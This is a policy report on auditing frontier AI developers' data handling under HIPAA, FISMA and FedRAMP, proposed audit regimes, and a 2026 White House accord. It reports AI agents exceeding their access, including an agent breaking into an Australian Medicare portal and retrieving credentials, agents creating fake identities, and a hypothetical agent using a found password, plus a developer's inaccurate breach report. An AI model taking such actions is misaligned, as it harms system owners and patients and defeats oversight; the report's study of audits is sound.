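A developer could instead prove which data it used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the training data and the order in which it was used. A verifier repeats some segments of the training and checks that the resulting weights match the saved ones closely enough. The verifier can also check whether each saved copy does unusually well on the data it has just trained on, as an authentic copy should.

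In experiments with fairly small language models, the method detected a wide variety of attempts to cheat. Repeating a whole frontier training run would cost about as much as the original, so a verifier would have to repeat only a sample of its segments. If the developer used forbidden chats in only one segment and the verifier repeated 1 percent of the segments, the verifier would miss the chats 99 times in 100. The verifier would also need access to the model and its training data, which developers guard closely.

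Zero-knowledge proofs could solve the secrecy problem by letting a developer prove mathematically that certain training steps on a fixed dataset produced a model, without revealing the dataset or the model. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas, Katz and Papadopoulos did this for an image model with 10 million parameters. Each training step took about 15 minutes to prove, although checking the proof took a fraction of a second. Frontier models are thousands of times larger and train for many thousands of steps, so the method would have to require far less computation before a developer could use it.

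Even a perfect proof would cover only one model and one dataset. It could show that a particular chat was absent from that dataset, but not that the developer had deleted the chat, since a copy could exist on a computer not used for training.

### Hardware attestation

Special hardware can provide evidence about what happens to new conversations. In remote attestation, a processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software loaded on a server and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A user's device can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the published software before sending any data.

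Apple has used this approach since 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests from iPhones. The phone sends a request only to servers whose software appears in a public log, and Apple designed that software to keep no user data after it replies. Researchers can inspect the published software to see whether it does what Apple promises.

Attestation could show that an AI developer's server ran software with no function for saving prompts. The server produces new evidence each time it starts, so an auditor could follow weekly software updates more easily than with an annual report. Someone would still have to read each new version, because a fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe.

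Attestation provides much less information about systems outside the attested server. If a conversation passes through a separate billing or safety system on its way to that server, that system could keep a copy. Attestation also provides no information about chats the developer stored before it installed the hardware, or about what an existing model has memorized.

Someone with physical access to a server may also be able to defeat this protection. In 2025, academic researchers showed that a person with such access could extract secret keys from widely used secure processors and forge attestations. An outsider would have difficulty breaking into a guarded data center, but the developer or its cloud host already has access. An auditor who suspected the developer would therefore need to inspect the servers in person or have someone independent control access to them.

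## One patient record in an AI developer that keeps changing

An auditor can test a log, a model or a server separately, but one patient's record may pass through all three, and through several companies. HIPAA and FISMA depend on someone being able to identify who holds the record and describe the systems that process it. This gets harder when the record moves and the companies change.

In a hypothetical case, a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital writes a discharge note for a patient with epilepsy and sends it to a frontier AI developer, whose model turns it into plain instructions for her to take home. FISMA applies because VA is a federal agency, and HIPAA applies because the eCFR's *Definitions*, part of HIPAA's regulations, lists the veterans' health care program as a health plan. At a private hospital, only HIPAA would apply.

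### Where the record goes

The developer's model runs on a cloud host's computers. The service saves the conversation in a log store, where a safety classifier flags it because the note mentions an overdose. An employee on the developer's safety team reads the conversation and sends it to a contracted firm of clinicians for a second opinion. Meanwhile, the hospital has the developer fine-tune a model on a few thousand of its notes, including this one.

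Then an engineer mistakenly builds a general medical model on top of the hospital's fine-tuned one, and the company publishes the weights for anyone to download.

| Step | Who holds the data | Do HIPAA duties follow? | Do FISMA duties follow? | What an auditor could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | VA | Yes | Yes | Risk analysis, authorization to operate, access records |
| AI service | Developer | Yes, as a business associate | Yes, for the service VA buys | Contract, account settings, FedRAMP evidence |
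| Cloud host | Hosting company | Yes, as a subcontractor | Yes | The host's own certification, encryption settings |
| Log store | Developer | Yes | Yes, but the assessment may omit it | Retention settings, and which people and automated jobs opened the log |
| Safety reviewer | Developer's employee | Yes, through the developer | Yes, through the developer | Access records, staff training |
| Outside contractor | Firm of clinicians | Yes, as a subcontractor | Yes, but the assessment may omit it | Contract, user accounts, copies on laptops |
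| Fine-tuned model | Developer | Probably, if someone can extract the note | Yes, while it serves VA | Training set, attempts to extract the note |
| Released weights | Anyone who downloads them | Not to strangers | No | A downloaded copy, but not strangers' computers |

The two laws cover most of this path. The eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* requires the developer to get written assurances from the cloud host and the contractor that they will protect the record. The host and the contractor must get the same assurances from any subcontractors they use. FISMA covers the systems that the developer runs for VA.

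But the hospital does not have to get assurances from the subcontractors itself, so it may not know that the firm of clinicians exists. An auditor starting at the hospital would have to ask the developer for its contracts, and then ask the contractor. Because HIPAA defines an information system as resources "under the same direct management control", the record passes through at least four systems, one each for the hospital, the developer, the host and the contractor. Each organization must evaluate only its own security, so no one is required to evaluate the record's whole path.

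It is less clear whether HIPAA covers the fine-tuned model. HIPAA protects identifiable health information in "any other form or medium", which seems broad enough to include model weights, but only if the model has memorized the note. The definitions include no test for deciding whether a model has memorized something.

### A year of changes

Over the next year, the developer changes something important every two months. HIPAA requires a new security evaluation after "environmental or operational changes" that affect patients' electronic records. For federal systems, NIST defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system", a definition FedRAMP adopted.

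FedRAMP, which now asks for notice of significant changes instead of approving them in advance, has the most detailed rules for a commercial service like this one. The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), distinguish four kinds of change:

- Routine recurring changes, such as ordinary software patches, need no notice.
- Adaptive changes adjust the existing service. The provider must give notice within 10 business days after finishing one.
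- Transformative changes alter the service's risks or require extensive new security work. The provider must give notice at least 30 business days before starting, again at least 10 business days before, and twice more afterwards.
- A change of certification class, for example from C to D, requires a new assessment.

These rules become mandatory on January 1, 2027, with grace periods, for services that are already certified. The table shows how they would apply to the hypothetical developer.

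| Month | Change | HIPAA | FISMA, through FedRAMP's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A new model replaces the old one | New evaluation if security is affected | Usually adaptive |
| 4 | The developer moves to another cloud host | New evaluation, and a contract with the new host | Transformative |
| 6 | The developer starts training on VA's notes | New evaluation, and the contract must allow the training | Transformative |
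| 8 | Another company buys the developer | New evaluation only if the sale affects security | Not among FedRAMP's examples |
| 10 | The developer moves the records to another country | New evaluation if security is affected | Transformative if large amounts of data move |

None of these changes requires the developer to bring in an outside assessor. FedRAMP recommends, but does not require, a third-party review before a transformative change if the security decisions need human judgment. HIPAA lets the developer's own staff do the evaluation and sets no deadline for it.

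The developer also decides which kind of change it is making. It must explain its choice in the notice, keep records of how it decided, and keep 12 months of notices available. An auditor arriving in December could list the year's adaptive and transformative changes and challenge any that seemed misclassified. Under HIPAA, the auditor would have to piece together the same history from whatever evaluations the company had done.

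FedRAMP lists adding a model to an approved AI service as an example of an adaptive change, as long as no federal data goes to a new service. This classification is reasonable if the new model only writes clearer instructions. But the new model might also be able to search files or run programs, which the old one could not do, and the hospital might not hear about the change until two weeks after the switch. A cautious developer would classify such a change as transformative.

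The documentation can also become outdated. After a transformative change, a provider has 30 business days to update its user guides and similar documents, but that rule does not require it to update the security plan. An assessor who relied on the plan in December might still read about a cloud host that the developer left in April.

### A new owner

The sale in month 8 could matter more than any of the technical changes, although it changes no systems on the day it closes. The new owner may have different plans for the data, and it may dismiss the security team or merge the log store with its own.

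Those later steps would probably trigger a new evaluation under HIPAA and a notice under FedRAMP's rules, but the change of plans might not. Suppose the buyer has an advertising business. Before the sale, sending the patient's note to the buyer would have been a disclosure, which HIPAA defines as releasing information outside "the entity holding the information". If the buyer absorbs the developer, the same transfer happens inside one company and becomes a "use". HIPAA restricts that too, and the business associate agreement still applies. But the auditor would no longer see data leaving the company, which is one of the easier signs of misuse to look for.

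A hospital can protect itself with a contract that requires notice of any sale and gives it the right to leave and have its data deleted. This works for a large customer such as VA, but a small clinic that accepted the developer's standard terms online would have little chance of getting such a contract.

### How much of the year an annual assessment describes

Suppose an assessor finishes describing the system on January 1 and the first material change comes two months later. The description is completely accurate for:

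2 ÷ 12 ≈ 17 percent of the year

That is the best case. If the assessor finishes at a random point between two changes, the next change is only a month away on average, and the figure falls to about 8 percent. If the report also takes six weeks to reach customers, most of them will never read an up-to-date report.

Two months is a realistic interval for model changes alone. In April 2026 the newest OpenAI model available to agencies was GPT-5.5. By July 24 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed, and then GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That is three new versions in about seven months, or one every 2.3 months, although the July date is for testing rather than release. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was new at the start of September, and Fable 5.2 came out in November. Anthropic also changed its retention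 rules for its most capable models in June, September and November.

But an old assessment is not worthless, because no single change replaces the whole system. Suppose each change makes a different tenth of the description wrong. Over the six two-month periods, the share that is still right averages:

(100 + 90 + 80 + 70 + 60 + 50) ÷ 6 = 75 percent

A description that is three-quarters right could be very useful to a customer who knew which quarter was wrong. FedRAMP's notices help customers identify the wrong part better than anything in SOC 2 reports or HIPAA evaluations.

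Smaller, more frequent reviews would also help. If an assessor re-examined only the changed part and finished within two weeks of each change, the description would be complete for about 47 of every 61 days, or 77 percent of the year. A frontier AI developer can afford six short reviews a year instead of one long one, and the cost would probably be modest if the assessor already knew the system.

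### Copies that neither law follows

A stranger who downloads the released weights is not a business associate, because they do nothing on the hospital's behalf. Neither HIPAA nor FISMA imposes any duties on them.

The developer would still be liable under HIPAA if the weights contained the note, because publishing them deliberately would count as a disclosure even under the narrow definition the Fifth Circuit used in the M.D. Anderson case. But a penalty would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Someone could modify the model and upload it under another name, and a year later nobody would know how many versions existed. An auditor could download one and try to extract the note, which would help the hospital decide whether to warn the patient.

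Open weights can also make an auditor's job much easier. If the hospital downloaded a general medical model and ran it on its own computers, the note would never go to the developer, its cloud host or its contractors. The model would stay the same until the hospital replaced it, so an annual assessment might stay accurate all year. The hospital would need the hardware and staff to run the model and might have to accept a less capable one, but that could be worthwhile for routine discharge instructions.

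Other copies fall outside HIPAA without anyone making a mistake. Suppose the patient gives her employer, a furniture factory, a doctor's letter about her seizures. A manager pastes the letter into a consumer chatbot to get help adjusting her shifts. The factory is not a covered entity, and neither is the chatbot's developer when it serves the manager. The patient did not choose to share her diagnosis with the developer and may never find out that the developer has it.

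HIPAA excludes employment records that a covered entity holds as an employer, so if she worked at the VA hospital, the letter in her personnel file would not be protected health information. FISMA would still protect VA's personnel system because it covers all kinds of federal information.

### AI agents as neither staff nor suppliers

Suppose the hospital replaces its chatbot with an AI agent that writes the discharge instructions, books the follow-up appointment and orders the medication. The agent has access to patients' records, much as an employee or contractor would, but it does not fit the rules for either.

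HIPAA defines a subcontractor as a "person" to whom a business associate delegates work. A person can be a human being, a corporation or some other entity, and a software agent is not obviously any of these. It cannot sign a contract or pay a fine. HIPAA also requires organizations to train their workforce and punish employees who break the rules, and neither duty makes much sense for software.

The Security Rule does cover software in other ways. A hospital must limit access to "persons or software programs" that have been granted rights, and must record and examine activity in its systems. These requirements settle most of the legal question, because they make the organization that runs the agent responsible for what the agent does, just as it is for a billing program.

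An assessor can read a billing program's code and list the records it will open. An agent is harder to audit this way because it chooses its steps as it works. If it cannot find the patient's usual dose, it might notice a password in an old setup file and use it to open the pharmacy database, and the list of permissions the assessor approved would still look correct.

An assessor could test for this by planting a fake password, giving the agent a task it cannot complete with its own permissions, and watching what it does. A good result would be reassuring about that version of the agent, but the assessor would need to repeat the test with each new model. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that Britain's AI Security Institute found this kind of behavior when it tested agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. Agents on both models took unauthorized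 actions, and one created fake online identities to get into secure systems.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance program, Medicare. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

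OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of its usual safeguards. OpenAI wanted the model to use published statistics to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, the model turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and found a way to run commands on the server.

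*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account. The agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records. OpenAI's models also accessed the systems of three other Australian bodies, including the Victorian health department, where they used an exposed access key.

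Most of the timeline comes from documents the Australian government gave to parliament, as described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Some of the later contacts come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | The agent broke into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident while reviewing billions of old runs |
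| September 10 | OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for tips from the public |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff saw the email in a daily check |
| September 15 | They confirmed the vulnerability and told the Australian Signals Directorate |
| About September 19 | The news reached the prime minister's office |
| September 22 | Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details |
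| September 28 | OpenAI published an apology |

Services Australia therefore waited 84 days for the email. For about the first 55, OpenAI apparently had not noticed the breach, although it had the logs. It then took at least another 29 days to tell the agency. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

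The email was inaccurate despite the extra time. It told Services Australia that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but OpenAI's statement less than three weeks later listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Services Australia could have changed its passwords on September 11 if it had known that the model had retrieved credentials.

### Why a breach law could miss it

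Most breach laws impose duties on the organization that holds the data. In this case that was Services Australia, which did not know about the breach. OpenAI did know, but it did not own the data or work for the agency.

HIPAA's notification rule would have had the same gap if the agent had broken into an American health agency's statistics site. OpenAI would not have been that agency's business associate, and aggregate statistics are not identifiable health information. A business associate must report security incidents to its customers, but no customer had hired OpenAI to run this experiment. FISMA requires federal agencies to report major incidents, but an agency can report an incident only after noticing it.

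Even if HIPAA's 60-day deadline had applied, OpenAI could have argued that it complied, because it sent its email about 29 days after recording the incident. HHS might have replied that a month was an "unreasonable delay", or that a diligent company would have found the breach in June.

An audit of OpenAI's products would probably have missed the incident too, because the model was not a product. A description of ChatGPT's controls could have been accurate on June 18.

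Without a legal duty, notification is up to the developer. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its model had compromised outside organizations' systems during an evaluation, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore. Nolan (2026) found that OpenAI confirmed its agents had hijacked a German wiki only after Reuters reported it.

Australia is considering a different kind of duty. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for cyber incidents that agents cause. The published recommendations create no new duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, though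 some headlines announced that Australia would mandate reporting. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

A narrower proposal in Australia shows how easily a law could miss the next case. Services Australia has had no legal power to make other organizations share information about breaches, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The federal auditor recommended requiring organizations that suffer a breach to tell the agency if the breach involves Medicare or welfare identifiers. That would help after an attack on a health insurer, but it would not have covered OpenAI, which caused a breach rather than suffering one and reported no access to anyone's personal records.

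A duty that covered OpenAI would have to depend on what a company's AI system did, regardless of who owned the data. Deciding which incidents to include would be difficult. HIPAA's definition of a security incident includes attempted as well as successful access, and a developer that runs billions of tests may find a great many failed attempts. Requiring a prompt report only when an agent gains access, and a periodic count of failed attempts, would keep the number of reports manageable. The agent's access to the Medicare portal would have required a prompt report, while its failed attempts at the other health agency would have gone into the periodic count.

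## Proposed audit regimes for frontier AI developers

A duty to report breaches would reveal some failures, but only after they happen. To judge beforehand whether a developer keeps its promises about data, customers rely mostly on the developer's own statements and on SOC 2 reports, which often cover only security. Researchers have proposed several broader checks, based on rules that already apply to hospitals, cloud companies and defense contractors.

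### The Defense Department's experience with self-attestation

Defense contractors keep sensitive government information on their own computers. The Defense Department used to accept their word that they protected it, but a 2019 audit found basic safeguards missing. Mitch and colleagues report that the contractors also managed known vulnerabilities badly. An October 2024 rule requires many of them to pass an outside assessment.

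HHS learned much the same from its HIPAA audits, having relied mainly on self-assessments before them.

The defense contractors' statements were unreliable even though their contracts spelled out their duties and they could lose business for a breach. The audit does not show how many contractors lied and how many misunderstood the rules. A frontier AI developer with a large security team is less likely than a 40-person machine shop to misunderstand such rules, but it has just as much reason to judge itself generously.

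The 2019 findings are good evidence against relying on self-attestation alone, but they can't establish that outside assessment works well. It sometimes fails, as it did with the payment card industry's faulty scanning tools.

### Three ways to enforce security standards

Mitch and colleagues designed three regimes for AI developers after studying existing ones, including HIPAA and FedRAMP. They also conducted 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Relatively few interviewees worked at AI developers, and some federal officials were reluctant to take part during the change of administration. The researchers could not establish which existing regimes produce the best security, so the ratings in the last row of the table are informed judgments.

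| | Mandatory standards | Authorization for federal use | Industry certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers, with duties that depend on the computing power used in training | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Developers that choose to join |
| Who runs it | A new institute in the Commerce Department | An AI office within FedRAMP | An industry consortium |
| Who checks | Government inspectors and testers | Approved third-party assessors | Auditors the consortium accredits |
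| Strongest penalty | Large fines, or a halt to training or deployment | Loss of authorization | Loss of certification, with public disclosure |
| Expected security | High | Medium | Medium-low |

Mandatory standards would need an act of Congress. The institute would sort developers into three tiers by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Operations in training | Main duties |
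|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ | A plan for resisting attacks by foreign governments, regular audits, and break-in tests by government experts |
| 10²³ to 10²⁶ | Baseline controls and yearly audits |
| Fewer than 10²³ | Registration, baseline controls and self-certification |

Developers would have to report significant security incidents within 72 hours. The listed examples include unauthorized access and stolen data, but it is unclear whether the rule would cover an AI agent that broke into someone else's website, as an OpenAI agent did in Australia.

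A developer that failed an audit would first get a deadline for repairs, such as 30 days for a critical failure. If it missed the deadline, the fine could be $100,000 to $500,000 for a moderate violation, such as reporting an incident late. For a critical one, such as willful negligence, fines would start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day. Total fines would stop at a fixed share of annual revenue, perhaps 2 percent. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be:

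$20 billion × 2% = $400 million

The daily fines would take 78 days to reach that amount, which is more than 180 times HIPAA's highest annual cap for violations of one provision. But a developer with no revenue yet would owe nothing, however powerful its models were. An order to stop training would probably worry either company more than the fine.

Computing power is a poor guide to how much sensitive data a company holds. A small model trained on a million patients' notes could fall in the lowest tier, where the developer certifies itself. A developer that trained an equally good model with a tenth of the computation might drop a tier while storing the same conversations. An audit regime for data handling would need another threshold, such as the number of people whose records the company holds.

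The second audit model, authorization for federal use, would extend FedRAMP to fill a gap. Developers can now offer models to agencies through approved cloud services without applying the full set of controls to the systems they use to build them. The extension would assess the developer too, so it could cover the training clusters that OpenAI's public FedRAMP documents do not mention. An authorization might last two years, with a reassessment after each major model update. If every new version counted as major, a company releasing one every 2.3 months would need about five reassessments a year.

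This model also ranks data by how much the government would be harmed if someone tampered with the AI. Personnel and financial records are in the lowest of its three levels, below law enforcement data and military intelligence. A benefits agency's chats, which contain Social Security numbers and details of illnesses, would probably be in the lowest level too, although a leak could seriously harm the people they describe.

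Under industry certification, a consortium of developers would write standards with security experts and publish each member's status in a registry. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's findings. Developers know their own systems well, so their requirements might be more practical than a regulator's and easier to keep up to date. However, a large member might leave if the consortium were strict enough to embarrass it. The electricity industry's standards body struggled to make utilities comply until Congress gave it the power to penalize them.

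All three models grew out of earlier RAND work on preventing the theft of model weights. Mitch and colleagues say their approaches could also help secure training data, but they leave others to write the specific controls. Even a strict version might therefore stop a thief from copying customers' conversations without limiting whether the developer may train on them.

### Four levels of assurance

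Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to address how much an auditor must see before a skeptical outsider should believe the result. Their audits would cover safety as well as security, including the theft of user data and the risk that a model reveals private information. The last column of the table shows how their levels would apply to data handling.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What it could establish about data |
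|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The model, some internal documents, and written statements about training | Whether the model readily reveals private text |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of the training data, samples of logs, incident records and staff interviews | Whether practice matches policy in the areas sampled |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All training data, model weights and relevant internal records | Whether the developer made any large undisclosed use of conversations |
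| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | The same, even if the developer tries hard to deceive the auditor |

The proposal recommends Level 1 for all frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, it described only Level 1 as achievable. It projected that Level 2 would become practical by the middle of the year, and the top two levels perhaps during 2027, if developers and funders invested heavily.

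Audits at the lower levels risk what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might find that the public chatbot protects conversations well but never learn that an internal research tool can open the same conversations with fewer restrictions. A Level 3 audit covers everything the company does.

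Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. Auditors would downgrade or withdraw a finding when an important condition changed, rather than on a single expiry date. They would review matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year. A new training run or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would monitor the settings that change from day to day.

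Repeating an audit after significant changes suits a fast-changing developer much better than issuing an annual certificate. A finding that one model was not trained on customers' conversations is no evidence about the next model, so auditors would have to check again at each training run. They would also need to watch for changes outside the models, since a developer could extend its data retention period from 30 days to two years without altering any model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

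### Auditors inside the company

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers also have their own auditors. Internal auditors examine a company's controls and report to its board rather than to the managers whose work they check. Banks and listed companies commonly have them. The proposal is mainly about catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone build a weapon, but the same auditors could check how the company handles data.

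The proposed audits would examine the models, the systems around them and how managers make decisions. Examining only how managers make decisions is cheap but can mislead. Before its 2017 breach, the credit bureau Equifax had documented its risks and its incident-handling procedures, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers used them.

A company could employ the auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues find that the most flexible arrangement is a chief auditor on staff who brings in specialists. This arrangement also lets the company limit what outsiders see. When the nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. This method protects secrets well, but the conclusions depend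 on the quality of the company's answers. Brundage and colleagues count the METR review among the first Level 1 audits.

Internal auditors have advantages in reviewing how a developer handles data. They can read raw logs without copying them outside the company, and they can complete an unscheduled review in six to eight weeks. They could also inspect a training set before training begins, when a customer's conversations are still easy to remove. An outside auditor who arrives six months later may find wrongly included conversations only after training, when the only sure remedy is to retrain the model.

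Internal auditors can't replace outside auditors. Gomez and colleagues present internal audit as a complement to external evaluations, and Brundage and colleagues consider it too dependent on the company to be credible on its own. A board that learned of a broken promise could keep the finding private. Managers might also withhold technical records, in which case the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

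### Testing a promise not to train on conversations

If a developer promises that "customer conversations are not used for training", an auditor would first have to settle what "customer" and "training" mean. "Customer" might exclude people who use the free version, and "training" might exclude building a classifier that detects misuse, or training on another model's summaries of conversations. With narrow enough definitions, the developer could pass an audit that most of its customers would consider worthless.

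| Design | Evidence it would demand | Who would see the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A plan for keeping conversations out of training, which inspectors compare with the actual process, if the regulator makes this a requirement | The regulator, which may name violators publicly |
| Federal authorization | A security plan and an assessor's tests, for government conversations only | FedRAMP and agencies |
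| Industry certification | A self-assessment and an outside audit, if the standards cover data use | The consortium; the public sees the certification status |
| Level 1 | Written statements, and attempts to make the model repeat planted text | The board and executives, sometimes regulators; the public gets a summary |
| Level 2 | Parts of the training data, samples of logs, and interviews with engineers | As for Level 1 |
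| Level 3 | The full training data and records of every major training run | As for Level 1, plus a body that oversees the auditors |
| Level 4 | The same records, with technical proof that nobody altered them | As for Level 3, probably with government involvement |
| Internal audit | Access permissions, logs, training data and interviews | The board and senior managers |

The difference between a sample and full access is large. Suppose the developer broke its promise and put 100,000 customer conversations into a training set of 1 billion documents. An auditor who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would expect to come across:

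10,000 × 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1 conversation

The auditor would have about a 37 percent chance of seeing no customer conversations, and might not recognize one as a customer's. With full access, the auditor could use software to compare every stored conversation with the whole training set. That would find exact copies, but it could miss reworded ones and any conversation the developer had since deleted. The auditor should therefore also check which automated jobs had read the conversation store, and plant some distinctive conversations before training starts.

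For most business customers, a Level 2 audit with those two additions would be much better than a written promise. It would probably catch a careless engineer who copied the wrong folder. A company determined to cheat could still show the auditor a clean training set and train on a different one. Only the higher levels try to rule that out.

### Objections and replies

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest companies. An audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.025 percent of revenue at a developer that earns $20 billion, but 25 percent at a startup that earns $20 million. Mitch and colleagues would give smaller developers lighter duties, and Brundage and colleagues would audit only companies whose AI is within about a year of the best available.

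Entry barriers are a more serious problem. Many defense suppliers, particularly startups with fewer than 50 employees, say that security rules make it hard to enter federal contracting, even though the government offers free counseling and training. The mandatory model could create similar barriers because its lowest tier has no minimum. Read literally, it would require a student to register a tiny model built for a class. Congress could easily fix that by exempting small models that use no sensitive data.

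Developers also worry about confidentiality, since an auditor with access to training data and model weights could leak them. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, and dividing the most sensitive material among the auditors. Such arrangements already exist on a small scale. Gomez and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave the testing group Apollo Research limited, temporary access to its models' internal reasoning so that Apollo could look for deception.

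These safeguards mainly protect the company's secrets rather than those of its customers, most of whom have not agreed to let an auditor read their chats. The comparison software could run on the developer's computers and give the auditor only the number of matches. The auditor would then have to confirm that the software had searched the real training set.

Any audit can turn into a checklist exercise. Setting goals and letting companies decide how to meet them does not always prevent this. HIPAA's Security Rule is flexible in this way, and some organizations still submitted template manuals that they had apparently never used. Giving the auditor freedom is probably more important. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests and widen an inquiry when they find something suspicious. An independent body, modeled on the board that oversees the financial auditors of public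 companies, would inspect the AI auditors' work and could revoke their credentials.

Few people know enough about AI, security and auditing to do this work, and many AI experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues propose training academic researchers and combining specialists from several organizations. The lead auditor could not own shares in the audited company, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose any they own. The shortage of auditors is easier to address because there are few frontier developers, whereas HIPAA covers more than a million organizations. If ten developers each needed a team of 20, the industry would need 200 auditors.

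Auditors of frontier AI developers would have few clients, which makes it harder for them to be independent. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees can raise doubts about the firm's independence. A firm that audited only five AI developers of equal size would get 20 percent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher for AI, but at Level 3 and above they would not let the audited company pay the auditor. A levy on all frontier developers could fund the audits instead, with a public body choosing the auditors, though this would almost certainly need a law.

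## The 2026 White House accord and federal audit bills

In September 2026, six companies promised President Trump that they would hire outside auditors themselves. Congress has not created a levy for AI audits or told a public body to choose the auditors. Members of Congress and AI developers have drafted bills that would give outside evaluators a legal role, and Congress has already passed a security provision for companies that sell AI to the Pentagon.

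### The four commitments

Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. "Super intelligence" here just means AI, as *AISN #83* explains (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

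Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not hack or otherwise enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Employees check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
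3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

According to Mascellino, the promise about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases of its models getting into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI reported incidents of their own.

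The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
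| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The companies must hire their auditors within 28 days of the meeting, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report on the meeting published in The Jerusalem Post, does not name any auditor a company has chosen.

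The deadlines are in an odd order, because the auditors arrive a month before there are any standards to audit against. The early start could be useful if the auditors point out that a draft standard is too vague to test. But an auditor that helps write the standard will later be checking its own work.

It is already somewhat unclear which organization one of the promises binds. Reports of the signing name xAI, while the December statement names SpaceX, which bought xAI earlier in the year. A committee of SpaceX's board would presumably oversee rockets and satellites as well as AI models.

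### Whether the audits cover data

The accord's audits are about model safety. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces most of the text, in which the auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Those controls, set out in the first layer, concern what models can do and how they behave. None of the four layers mentions how a company stores, uses or deletes people's data.

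There is some overlap, because a model that breaks into a computer may find personal records there. The table applies the accord's wording to five hypothetical events.

| Event | Would the auditor have to look into it? |
|---|---|
| An AI agent hacks a government health website while looking for statistics | Yes |
| An AI agent opens a store of customers' chats that it was not supposed to use | Probably, as unintended access |
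| An engineer adds chats from users who had opted out to a training set | No |
| The company keeps deleted chats for years | No |
| A thief steals training data from a supplier | No |

The accord covers the first two events only because a model caused them, though the last three involve the same data risks. A patient whose deleted conversation ends up in a training set is no better off if a person, rather than a model, put it there.

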